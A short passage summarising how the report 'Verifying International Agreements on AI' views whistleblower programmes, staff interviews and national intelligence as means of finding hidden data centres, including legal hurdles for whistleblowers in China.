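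*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as further ways to find hidden sites, but it considers the effectiveness of all three unclear. A whistleblower programme, for example, depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. In China it would also need a change in the law or a formal exemption, because an engineer who told a foreign inspectorate about a secret data centre could be prosecuted for leaking state secrets or intelligence.
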